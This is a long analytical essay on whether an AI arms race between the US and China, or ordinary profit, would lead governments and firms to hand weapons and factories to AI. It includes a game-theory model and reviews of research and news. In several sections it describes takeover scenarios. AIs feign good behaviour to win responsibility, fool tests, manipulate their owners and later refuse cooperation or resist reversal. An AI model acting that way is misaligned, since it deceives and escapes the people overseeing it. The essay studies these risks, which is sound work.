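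If the rival holds back, handing control to AI is worth 4(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that an AI doesn't stay loyal. Holding back is worth a certain 3, so handing over is better when p is below 0.25. If the rival hands over, doing the same is worth 2(1 − p)² on average, because both AIs have to stay loyal, while holding back is worth 1 − p. Handing over is then better when p is below 0.5.

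| Risk per handover | Rival holds back: value of handing over / holding back | Rival hands over: value of handing over / holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 / 3 | 1.62 / 0.9 | Hand over, whatever the rival does |
| 30% | 2.8 / 3 | 0.98 / 0.7 | Do what the rival does |
| 60% | 1.6 / 3 | 0.32 / 0.4 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

When the chance of a takeover is below 25% per handover, handing over is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments hand over and both do worse than if neither had. They may also run a greater risk than either leader meant to accept, because two handovers at 24% each bring the chance of a takeover to 42%.

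When the risk is between 25% and 50%, each government wants to match the other, so it is stable for both to race or for both to hold back. Which happens depends on how much they trust each other, but they do not need complete trust. At a risk of 30%, a leader should hold back if he is at least 58% confident that the rival is doing the same. At 40%, he needs to be only 17% confident. Fairly crude inspections might be enough for leaders who take misalignment seriously.

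In this game, a leader who is sure that the other side is holding back will accept a takeover risk of up to 25%, and one who is sure that it has let go will accept up to 50%. Above 50%, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the rivalry has only a limited effect.

These thresholds depend heavily on the size of the military edge. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons still protect a country that falls behind, handing over control alone might be worth 3.2 instead of 4, and being left behind 1.8 instead of 1. The thresholds would drop to about 6% and 10%, so even a modest fear of misalignment would be enough to keep both governments from handing over control.

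The assumption that the two AIs go wrong independently also matters, and it does not hold in AI 2027, where both are misaligned. If the AIs were always either both loyal or both disloyal, the second handover would add no danger. A government would then follow its rival in handing over control unless the AIs were certain to be disloyal, so holding back would never be a dominant strategy.

### What leaders believe about the AI

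Leaders decide whether to give AI control based on the risk they perceive, which may have little to do with the actual risk. By mid-2028 in AI 2027, American officials have stopped worrying much about Agent-5. But OpenBrain's safety case covers only malicious requests. An AI can refuse to help terrorists and still be working for itself, so an official who is reassured about a takeover by the safety case has misread it.

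A leader who is less worried about AI takeover can cause a more worried rival to hand over control too. Suppose that the President thinks each handover carries a 5% risk of takeover, and China's General Secretary thinks it carries a 30% risk. The President hands over control regardless of what China does. The General Secretary would have held back if the Americans had, but once they go ahead, his best choice is to follow, even though he believes there is a 51% chance that one AI or the other will take over. The two leaders in the story are in much the same position when the President turns down the treaty.

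Experts' estimates of the risk differ enough to fall on opposite sides of the thresholds. Kokotajlo told Patel that his probability of catastrophe from AI was about 70%, and Alexander gave about 20%. These estimates cover the whole future, so they are not quite the game's p. But a leader who used Alexander's number for a single handover would hand over control, while one who used Kokotajlo's would not, even after China had done so.

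Evidence of misalignment may not raise the estimate as much as it should. Alexander observed that people explain away each failure because they understand how it happened. He said that ten years ago people would have called a lying AI a clear warning, but now AIs lie all the time and people blame training. He expects developers to train away one strange behavior after another until the AI stops making mistakes that worry anyone.

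Patel thought that a conspiracy among so many copies would be discovered, because a copy cut off from the others would have to invent a story and would get caught. Kokotajlo expects such warning signs, but he replied that by then AI would already have spread through half the economy and news reports about Chinese killer drones would be scaring people. He was not certain that one suspicious incident would stop them.

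If he is right, the rivalry has two effects. It makes falling behind look worse, which may be a sensible reason to accept more risk. It also makes people discount evidence that the risk is high, which is a mistake however dangerous China is. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think the first effect alone might lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were lagging behind a rival.

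### Research on competition and loss of control

In a paper published in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence brings three dangers: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. They argue that people might lose control because unsafe AI is faster and easier to build than safe AI, and a race leaves less time, money and people for safety research. They add that secrecy makes public debate harder and that the two countries stop sharing what they learn about safety.

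Most of this concerns building the AI rather than what governments let it control afterward. Their paper therefore explains how haste could leave Agent-4 misaligned better than it explains why anyone would later give Agent-5 control of the factories. They do link competition to handing over control when they discuss nuclear weapons. They write that automatic launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. By this reasoning, the country that is behind has more reason to hand over control. In AI 2027 that would be China, although the United States hands over just as much.

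Rendall and colleagues also answer the best-known argument for racing, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would give the United States room to slow down and get safety right. They reply that he assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. Kokotajlo used to hope for something like Aschenbrenner's plan but has become disillusioned. He told Patel that a company with a lead of three or six months would probably just carry on. He would not let China take the lead either, which he called a terrible future, and he thinks a good outcome requires slowing down somewhat without losing.

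In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues asked whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct great-power war also make loss of control more likely. They focus on "affordances", the permissions and abilities that people give an AI, such as access to secret data or the right to act without approval. A government under attack may grant these because it is short of time and staff. Their strongest case is a fragile state in a long war, where AI does work that officials used to do.

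That case does not describe the United States of 2028, which has plenty of officials and is not at war. The mechanism that does apply is the belief that whoever deploys first will gain a lasting advantage. The paper describes loss of control as its most speculative part and gives no numbers for it. It also leaves open whether small wars add more pressure than ordinary competition over AI would. If they do, the first government to give up control might be a desperate one with no hope of matching either superpower.

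*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey chapter for an AI safety textbook, classifies race dynamics as a risk amplifier, which makes every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. That reasonably describes the rivalry in AI 2027. The rivalry greatly increases the harm that a disloyal AI can do, though it does not make Agent-5 disloyal.

### What armed forces did in 2025 and 2026

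So far, real governments have been buying AI and deciding who may limit its use. None has publicly put an AI in charge of its weapons factories, but officials have made choices about speed and human control, and some gave rivalry as their reason.

American leaders do talk about a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise to stay ahead of China. In June 2026 he directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, comes closest to Alexander's argument. In it Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which speed wins, and tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. If "alignment" has its usual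 meaning in AI, this is the same comparison as in the game.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, is older and more cautious. Issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The word "appropriate" leaves the department a lot of discretion. So does the term "autonomous weapons", because nobody can agree on what it means, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A Senate committee approved its own rules in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the vote did not make them law.

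The sharpest conflict over human control was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude was the first frontier AI model on the government's classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use commercial models for "all lawful use cases". Anthropic objected to their possible use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that attack targets without human intervention. In February Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively bars defense contractors from doing business with it. That label usually goes to foreign adversaries.

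A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, but in September an appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed three major panel rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

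This dispute supports the arms-race view less than it may seem to. Competition with China is not part of Vincent's account. The quarrel was over whether a supplier may forbid something that the law allows, and a defense secretary could take the Pentagon's side even if the United States had no rival. The supplier's permission would also not necessarily lead to use, since the directive on human judgment would still apply. But a government did punish a company that tried to keep a person in the loop. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the Pentagon had not reconciled its demand for lethal autonomous weapons with an American commitment that military AI comply with international law.

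Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The organizers want a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and a first working version of the command by October 1, according to the timetable Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary laws, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

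The stated purpose is to build cheap drones in large numbers and win "the cost exchange" by making an enemy spend more to stop a weapon than it cost to build. The mission statement names no rival country. The planners may well have China in mind, since a one-page list of deadlines has little reason to explain grand strategy, but cheap drones would appeal to almost any army that had watched the war in Ukraine. The mission statement also leaves out how much a human operator must approve, so the command could greatly expand the use of drones without settling that question.

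Outsiders know much less about Chinese practice. China's armed forces have talked for years about "intelligentized" warfare, and in September 2025 they showed uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and ground robots at a parade in Beijing. An American planner would have learned almost nothing from the parade about the rules for firing these machines, including whether Chinese commanders keep humans in the loop, and might have assumed the worst.

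The two governments have agreed on human control in one area. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi said that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is easy to keep if neither side wanted to automate the decision, and neither can readily check whether the other is keeping it. But the rivalry is most dangerous and time is shortest with nuclear weapons, so if competition always made governments give up control, they should have given it up there first. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for retaliation because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders, but for the most part both superpowers kept the decision to launch in human hands for four decades.

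## The view that profit and usefulness would be enough

Kokotajlo gives rivalry with China as one motive for building robots, but he doubts that it is necessary. He told 80,000 Hours that without China there would still be "just ordinary economic competition", and that investors would fund robots for profit. If he is right, a misaligned AI could get control of factories without an arms race.

Kokotajlo expects the first superintelligence to arrive in an economy that has otherwise changed little, because the leading companies are trying to automate AI research before other work, such as law. The slowness of the physical world would soon limit what it could do. Its owners would then need machines that can move things, whatever they wanted to do next. Kokotajlo's examples are making money, fixing the roads and beating China, and only the last of these depends on having a rival.

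He expects investors to spend more as earlier investments make money. Those unwilling to spend a trillion dollars on datacenters might spend $100 billion, and then the trillion if the first investment is profitable. Investors in a working superintelligence would have earned back their money many times over and would be eager to fund whatever it recommended.

Kokotajlo adds that AI companies, in peacetime and under ordinary managers, have roughly tripled their training computing power each year, about as fast as American fighter production grew during the Second World War. However, some of the increase in computing power comes from better chips rather than more of them. American leaders also already describe AI as a race, so the motive may not be purely commercial.

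*AI 2027* also includes commercial rivalry from the start. OpenBrain is fighting "twin arms races", against China and against American competitors that are three to nine months behind. In early 2026 several competitors release models that match or beat OpenBrain's best public one, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a stronger model, a decision in which China plays no part.

The AI Futures Project partly supports this view when it calls the race an "excuse" for something people wanted to do anyway. In its list of takeaways, it says people will deploy superintelligences widely because they are so useful, and it mentions the international race mainly to explain why developers cut corners on safety. But in the same summary it also treats the race as a real cause, which affects what happens in a way that an excuse does not. In its account, the government deploys AI throughout the military partly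 because the AI does so well on tests and partly because of China. Usefulness might have been enough to get the AI into offices and laboratories, but the project does not claim in the summary that it was enough for the armed forces.

### Who would hand over what

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already described a similar transfer of control through markets in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from the goals people actually have. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and an investor can see wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. AI trained by trial and error gets very good at improving the measured results, so investors, officials and lawmakers hand it more and more decisions, and those results look excellent. Eventually, an investor with shares in a hugely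 profitable company may want to use the money to change something, but his AI advisers may only manipulate him into thinking he has.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, also an AI safety researcher, describes a scenario in which managers are the first to be replaced. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Manufacturers join them, using robots that can build almost anything, given materials, electricity and a site. Critch calls this network a "production web" because it can run without any input from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers and given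 them very generous retirement packages.

This is close to what Agent-5 gains in the special zones, but here no government sets out to arm itself. Critch credits an earlier version of the idea to Scott Alexander, who in 2016 coined the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without people. Alexander now stresses the arms race, so he presumably thinks that markets could also produce this outcome but that the race would produce it sooner.

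*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader transfer, in which executives delegate investment, hiring and supply chains to AI, and officials delegate administration, policing and the drafting of laws. The paper argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they needed people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labor, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and people then have less influence as workers, customers and taxpayers.

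### Why nobody would stop it

A company that refuses to automate falls behind one that does. Critch compares this competition to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In his story, too, the ending is the same whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first. By this reasoning, making one company's AI safer would achieve little unless the competitive pressure on all of them eased.

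The company's board might notice that something was wrong, but in Critch's story the automated firms settle their accounts in digital currencies, which leaves auditors no useful trail. Courts judge the firms by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting cheap goods. In one version of the story, people ask their governments to shut down the web of automated companies, and the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

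Christiano made a related point on the AXRP podcast in 2021. He said that once society has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers, it has no other way to get the work done, the AIs could resist, and almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them AIs, would oppose going back.

Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one part of society can weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, it protects their incomes, but they come to depend on the state while it no longer depends on their taxes. In AI 2027, politicians spend generously on the unemployed, and people are content. According to this argument, the people are also losing their leverage over the government at a time when they may need it.

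All of these accounts have to explain why governments do not step in. Two carmakers in the same country share a government, which could order both to keep a person in charge of their plants. The United States and China have no such authority above them. The explanations include public confusion and dependence on AI, but each also includes competition between countries. In *What failure looks like*, states that put on the brakes "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". In Critch's account, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose significance, and Kulveit and colleagues list geopolitical competition first among the reasons for states to adopt AI. The market accounts therefore do not need an arms buildup, but they still rely partly on rivalry between states.

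### Whether the AIs need to scheme

Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose control without any AI planning a power grab, even if every system did what its own user asked. They therefore think that aligning each AI with its developers' intentions would not be enough to keep people in control.

In the part of Christiano's essay about measurable goals, no AI schemes. In the other part, training happens to produce some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well because good behavior earns them more responsibility, and testing for niceness mainly teaches them to seem nice. They offer useful services and sensible policy advice until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Then they stop cooperating, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Agent-5 is much closer to these AIs than to the ones that only pursue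 measurable goals.

The production web could also arise without a conspiracy, but only if something went wrong with the companies' goals. Competition alone cannot explain why an automated firm would neglect its shareholders. A company with a loyal AI could automate just as completely, trade just as fast and still pay its profits to its human owners. Those owners might tolerate some pollution, as owners do now, but they would have strong reason to stop before the air ran out. Critch's companies don't stop because training gave them goals that nobody can read and that loosely amount to maximizing production.

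This means that profit could replace China as the reason for the factories in AI 2027, but it could not replace Agent-5's misalignment as the reason people die in 2030. Christiano's picture also fits the scenario's timing imperfectly. He expects it to describe the world less well the faster AI improves, because society then has less time to deploy AI widely and the same problems arise inside a single laboratory. In the scenario, Agent-5 goes from a new model to the planner of a national industrial buildup in less than a year.

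### A carmaker's choice

Suppose two carmakers each sell 200,000 similar cars a year at $30,000. A car costs $28,000 to make if people run the plant and $25,200 if an AI runs the plant alone. If people must approve the AI's major decisions, delays add $700, which brings the cost to $25,900. These made-up figures illustrate the pressure on a company when its competitor hands its plant to an AI and starts cutting prices.

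| Price of a car | Yearly profit if people run the plant | If AI runs it and people approve major decisions | If AI runs it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $400 million | $820 million | $960 million |
| $27,500 | –$100 million | $320 million | $460 million |
| $25,500 | –$500 million | –$80 million | $60 million |

The competitor's decision makes refusing AI control unaffordable, even though that control is worth the same $560 million a year at every price. At a price of $30,000, a cautious owner who keeps people in charge still earns $400 million. After the price falls to $27,500, he loses money every year, and if he closes, the buyer of his plant will probably automate it.

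The company keeps human approval longer than human management. Approval costs $140 million a year, which the company can afford when its cars sell for $27,500 but not when they sell for $25,500. Ordinary competition therefore removes this last human check only when prices get close to the lowest possible cost. That could take years, and it might never happen among carmakers whose customers pay extra for a brand.

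The owners also have too little reason to worry about a catastrophe. Suppose the company is worth $5 billion and AI control carries some yearly risk of a disaster that would destroy it along with much else. Shareholders counting only their own money should accept a risk of up to about 11% a year, the point at which the expected loss equals $560 million. That figure would be the same whether the disaster killed a thousand people or a billion, unless the law made them pay more than their shares are worth. They would care about their own lives too. But once other companies have handed over their plants, one more plant may add little to the danger, and refusing would still cost its owners the full $560 million.

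### Robots on sale in 2026

Sales of humanoid robots are growing very fast from a low base. Companies shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier, which implies about 4,700 in the first half of 2025. These figures come from the market research firm IDC, cited in Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reported in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. The special zones in AI 2027 make 50,000 robots of all kinds in a day and a half.

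Who buys the robots matters as much as how many are shipped, because a robot that goes to a university laboratory or a trade show is poor evidence that robots save factories money. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports that industrial use is growing and that many manufacturers are expanding production capacity. These manufacturers therefore expect many more orders. If factories keep buying robots after trying them, Kokotajlo's economic argument will look considerably stronger.

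It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the market. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), slightly more than in IDC's count. Stanciuc (2026), in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*, attributes their dominance to cheap hardware and a deep supply chain, but also to heavy state backing. Beijing may be supporting the industry for jobs, exports or strategic reasons, and shipments would rise in any of these cases. Whatever the motive, American officials could well come to see their main rival's dominance of the market as a military problem.

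Robot shipments also measure only part of the handover. A humanoid that carries boxes where a manager tells it to is a new kind of machine tool, whereas Agent-5 does the manager's job. The 2026 figures are good evidence that companies will buy robots when they can, but almost no evidence about whether they will let an AI run the company.

### What slows profitable technology down

Many profitable technologies spread slowly. Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo in an interview how much lobbyists, regulations and people's reluctance to learn new tools would hold the robots back. "Enormously," he replied, and said this was why the transformation takes a whole year in AI 2027.

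But his one-year estimate starts from wartime production, which makes sense only if fear of China produces similar urgency in 2028. If the only motive is profit, neither the wartime baseline nor the estimate applies. The commercial version of the story needs its own timetable, based on how long companies take to build things when neighbors can sue and officials feel no urgency.

Liability could delay the carmaker even if regulators did not. If an AI redesigned its assembly line and a robot crushed a worker, the company would have to show it had taken reasonable care, and it might have no engineer who understood the design. An insurer would probably charge a lot to cover that risk, or refuse to cover it until other plants had a safety record. Superintelligence could help by explaining its designs and running better tests, but some of the evidence for safety comes only with years of use.

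Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and accept that it could transform the economy, but they think the pace at which people and organizations change will limit how quickly it does so. AI also suits some of a carmaker's work better than the rest. Managers can count defects every evening, but they have no set of right answers to check against when persuading a town to accept a second plant.

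Some rules can instead encourage automation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies employing people must meet minimum wage and safety standards and pay payroll taxes, while few comparable rules apply to AI. A law that makes workers safer or better paid can therefore give their employer another reason to replace them. Permits for land and electricity, by contrast, delay a factory whether it uses people or AI.

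People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it implausible that a society would move toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and expects movements for and against AI to redirect or even reverse its spread. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička's criticism still seems fair, because people who lose their jobs in such a scenario can usually vote for some years before they lose their influence. But he also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so strong opposition in one country might mainly move the factories to another.

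The slow-adoption objection gives good reasons to expect a commercial buildup to take years longer than the one in AI 2027, but weaker reasons to think that companies would turn down an AI that cut their costs by a tenth. The extra years could be valuable, since people would have more chances to discover that the AI was misaligned while it still depended on them.

### Weapons and waived rules

Profit is a much weaker explanation for letting AI fire weapons without human approval. A carmaker can give AI control of its own plant, but a government decides how its army uses missiles. An arms manufacturer gets paid whether or not an officer has to approve each launch. It might lobby for more autonomy to sell more drones, but the government would still decide, usually with an enemy in mind.

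Critch's stories follow this division. Most of his production-web stories need no armies, and weapons that fire automatically appear in a separate story, the "flash war". In it, two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, and each sets its system to retaliate without waiting for a person. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. A faster version of the production web includes lethal drones, which visit national leaders to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. Critch does not explain who allowed the automated companies to have the drones.

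*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a motive that requires neither profit nor a foreign enemy. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, and officers sometimes overthrow governments, so a ruler who trusted AI to obey might prefer it to them. This motive could matter a great deal in a dictatorship, but it is a poor fit for the American commanders in AI 2027, whose only reservation about Agent-5's offer is that it takes humans out of the loop.

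The special zones are a less clear case. Governments do relax rules for economic reasons, as China did in Shenzhen to attract industry and as some of Critch's countries do to attract automated companies. But neighbors, unions and established firms that stand to lose from a zone created for profit can often win delays or concessions. In AI 2027, a network of AI-planned zones appears within months. Companies would ask for that even without a military emergency, but officials would then have much less reason to grant it so quickly or on such a scale.

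## The view that the China race is an argument used to escape rules

People who want Washington to waive a rule have often given China as the reason. Some critics think that the people who talk about a race have helped create it. If the critics are right, Agent-5's argument to the generals in mid-2028 is one that American companies have been making to Congress for about ten years.

In AI 2027, people also use the race argument before Agent-5 exists. After the leaked memo turns the public against OpenBrain in October 2027, the tech industry and the intelligence agencies insist that an arms race is on and that America must be first. Congress doesn't believe them and issues subpoenas. The Oversight Committee is more receptive and votes to keep using Agent-4.

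### The lobbying record

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says American fears of losing began in 2017, when China announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to explain to the Senate how a political consultancy had obtained users' data. He warned the senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would cause Americans to fall behind Chinese competitors.

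In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and cited the rivalry as a reason to build datacenters faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data.

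The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim that treats technology companies as power brokers. It traces how the industry used the race to seek export controls and military contracts as well as lighter regulation. One of the four wrote the article and another edits Transformer, so the two works are not independent. But most of the paper's evidence is testimony, advertisements and policy submissions, which anyone can look up.

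Motives are harder to establish. Transformer accepts that some of these people sincerely fear China, but it also reports that one American intelligence official concluded that a warning about China from OpenAI's Sam Altman was a sales pitch. In 2017 Altman had told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at almost any mental task.

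People use the race with China to justify opposite policies, which cannot both be the best way to win. This is the best sign that the argument is one of convenience. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips out of China. The Trump administration has also used it to justify selling American chips as widely as possible, and the chipmaker Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get any proposal through by linking it to China.

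This view overstates the argument's influence. Policymakers almost everywhere in Washington listen to it, but it does not always persuade them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters called essential to beating China, and the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the reason he gave was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

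Little that China has done looks like a race to AGI. Transformer reports that AI+, Beijing's main AI plan, concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the view that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. This evidence is about what China wanted up to early 2026, and its government could change its mind quickly, as it does in AI 2027 when hawks in the Communist Party warn China's leader that he can no longer ignore the race.

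### Whether dropping the rules makes a country safer

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), examines what people use the race to justify, leaving aside whether the race is real. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety oversight, because it will then lead in AI. He found versions of this belief in statements by senators, the vice president and the largest AI companies. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI suggested that state rules could undermine national security. Even Anthropic, which presents itself as cautious, asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment.

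The belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow a country down, and if speed improves security more than oversight does. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up its safeguards for a lead may end up with neither. He argues that clear rules often help companies, because uncertainty about liability can stop a project. He also expects deregulation to spread tools for propaganda and biological weapons, and eventually to lead to the use of AI that nobody can control.

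Abiri's evidence for the first assumption is weaker than it looks. A two percent gap on a leaderboard can mean a delay of months, and the AI Futures Project put the gap at about seven months in August 2026. On the second, he himself notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Car companies had decades to adapt to emission standards, but an AI company three months ahead of a rival would have much less time.

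Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, though he warns that outsiders have to infer motives there from public statements and revised drafts. When the government finalized its 2023 rules on generative AI, it dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept security assessments and the duty to respect "core socialist values". Beijing thus gave up rules that mainly burdened companies and kept those that protected the Communist Party. If that is typical, governments in competition drop the rules they care about least, and human approval of an AI's decisions would survive only if leaders thought it protected them.

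### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), object to the word "race". The space race ended when somebody stood on the Moon, but they see no comparable endpoint in AI. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They think officials who want that should say so openly.

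They also argue that a leader helps its followers catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Chinese companies have also copied more directly, by collecting the answers of Anthropic's models to train their own. Anthropic counted more than 16 million such exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

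The usual reply is that an AI that rapidly improves itself could turn a short lead into a long one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware, factories and electricity as the final limits, and they think America's competitors may have the advantage in some of these.

This argument is stronger against rushing to build Agent-5 than against the special zones. Arbel and Tokson name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute both leads to industrial capacity and manufacturing skill that rivals cannot easily copy. The zones exist to produce that capacity and skill. A general could accept their whole case about software and still conclude that the United States must not fall behind in robot factories, because it could lose a war even if the race has no finish line.

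Their main worry does apply to him. They think a race pushes people to delegate too much to AI, because overseers are slow, and gives companies an excuse to neglect safety. That pressure would be just as strong in a race with no end, and might last longer.

### Real zones and the ones in the story

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", begins by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers and faster approval of AI infrastructure, and discourages state regulation. An executive order Trump signed the same day covers datacenters that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and much of the equipment that serves them. It tells agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land, including land on military bases. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites to offer, including Oak Ridge in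 Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs.

"Freedom cities" would go further. Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten new cities on federal land while campaigning in 2023. In the same speech he said that America, not China, should lead in flying cars, but he mostly promised cheaper homes and a better life. Supporters have since lobbied for cities exempt from some federal rules, so that companies could try new drugs or small nuclear reactors there sooner.

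China routinely uses zones. Since 2020, Beijing has let companies test self-driving cars in a demonstration zone on its southeastern edge. Officials first required a person in the driver's seat and later allowed some cars to run with the seat empty. Pilot sites for humanoid robots are more modest. At a training center that opened in Shanghai in January 2025, robots from different makers practice tasks such as folding clothes while the center collects the data. The makers get shared equipment and public money, which they probably need more than exemptions from rules.

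| | Rules waived | Who plans | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special zones in AI 2027 | Whatever slows the building of factories and laboratories | Agent-5 or its Chinese counterpart | The government in law, though it depends on the AI |
| American datacenter order | Parts of environmental review | The companies that build | A later president, Congress or, in part, the courts |
| Freedom cities (proposed) | Selected federal rules | Developers and a local authority | Depends on the charter |
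| Beijing's self-driving zone | The need for a driver, in stages | City officials and companies | The city |

The real cases most resemble the story in how rules are waived. The datacenter order already speeds up construction of what Agent-5 would need first, and it presents speed as a matter of national strength. None of the real cases resembles the story in how production is planned. Companies decide what to build in the American cases, while officials have more say in the Chinese ones. People also run AI 2027's own Chinese zone of 2026, a quite ordinary site with a huge datacenter, offices and homes for researchers beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. Going from there to an AI that plans every factory is a much larger step than going from today's datacenter rules to broader exemptions.

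Ending a special zone can be easy or very hard. Trump's order canceled an order Biden had issued on the same subject six months earlier, and little had yet been built under Biden's. In 2022, the Honduran Congress repealed the law that allowed privately run zones with their own regulations. Próspera, one such zone on the island of Roatán, continued to operate, and the company that runs it filed a claim for nearly $11 billion, about two thirds of the government's annual budget. Its investors had relied on a promise of decades of legal stability. In AI 2027, Wall Street has trillions of dollars in the special zones, so a president who wanted to close them would probably face the investors and their lawyers well before the AI had to resist.

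The Trump administration has also moved toward oversight. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this as a sharp change of course. The review is voluntary (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*), so companies can decline it. Still, the administration was willing to ask US companies to wait, even though it talks constantly about winning the race.

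### The case that the contest is real

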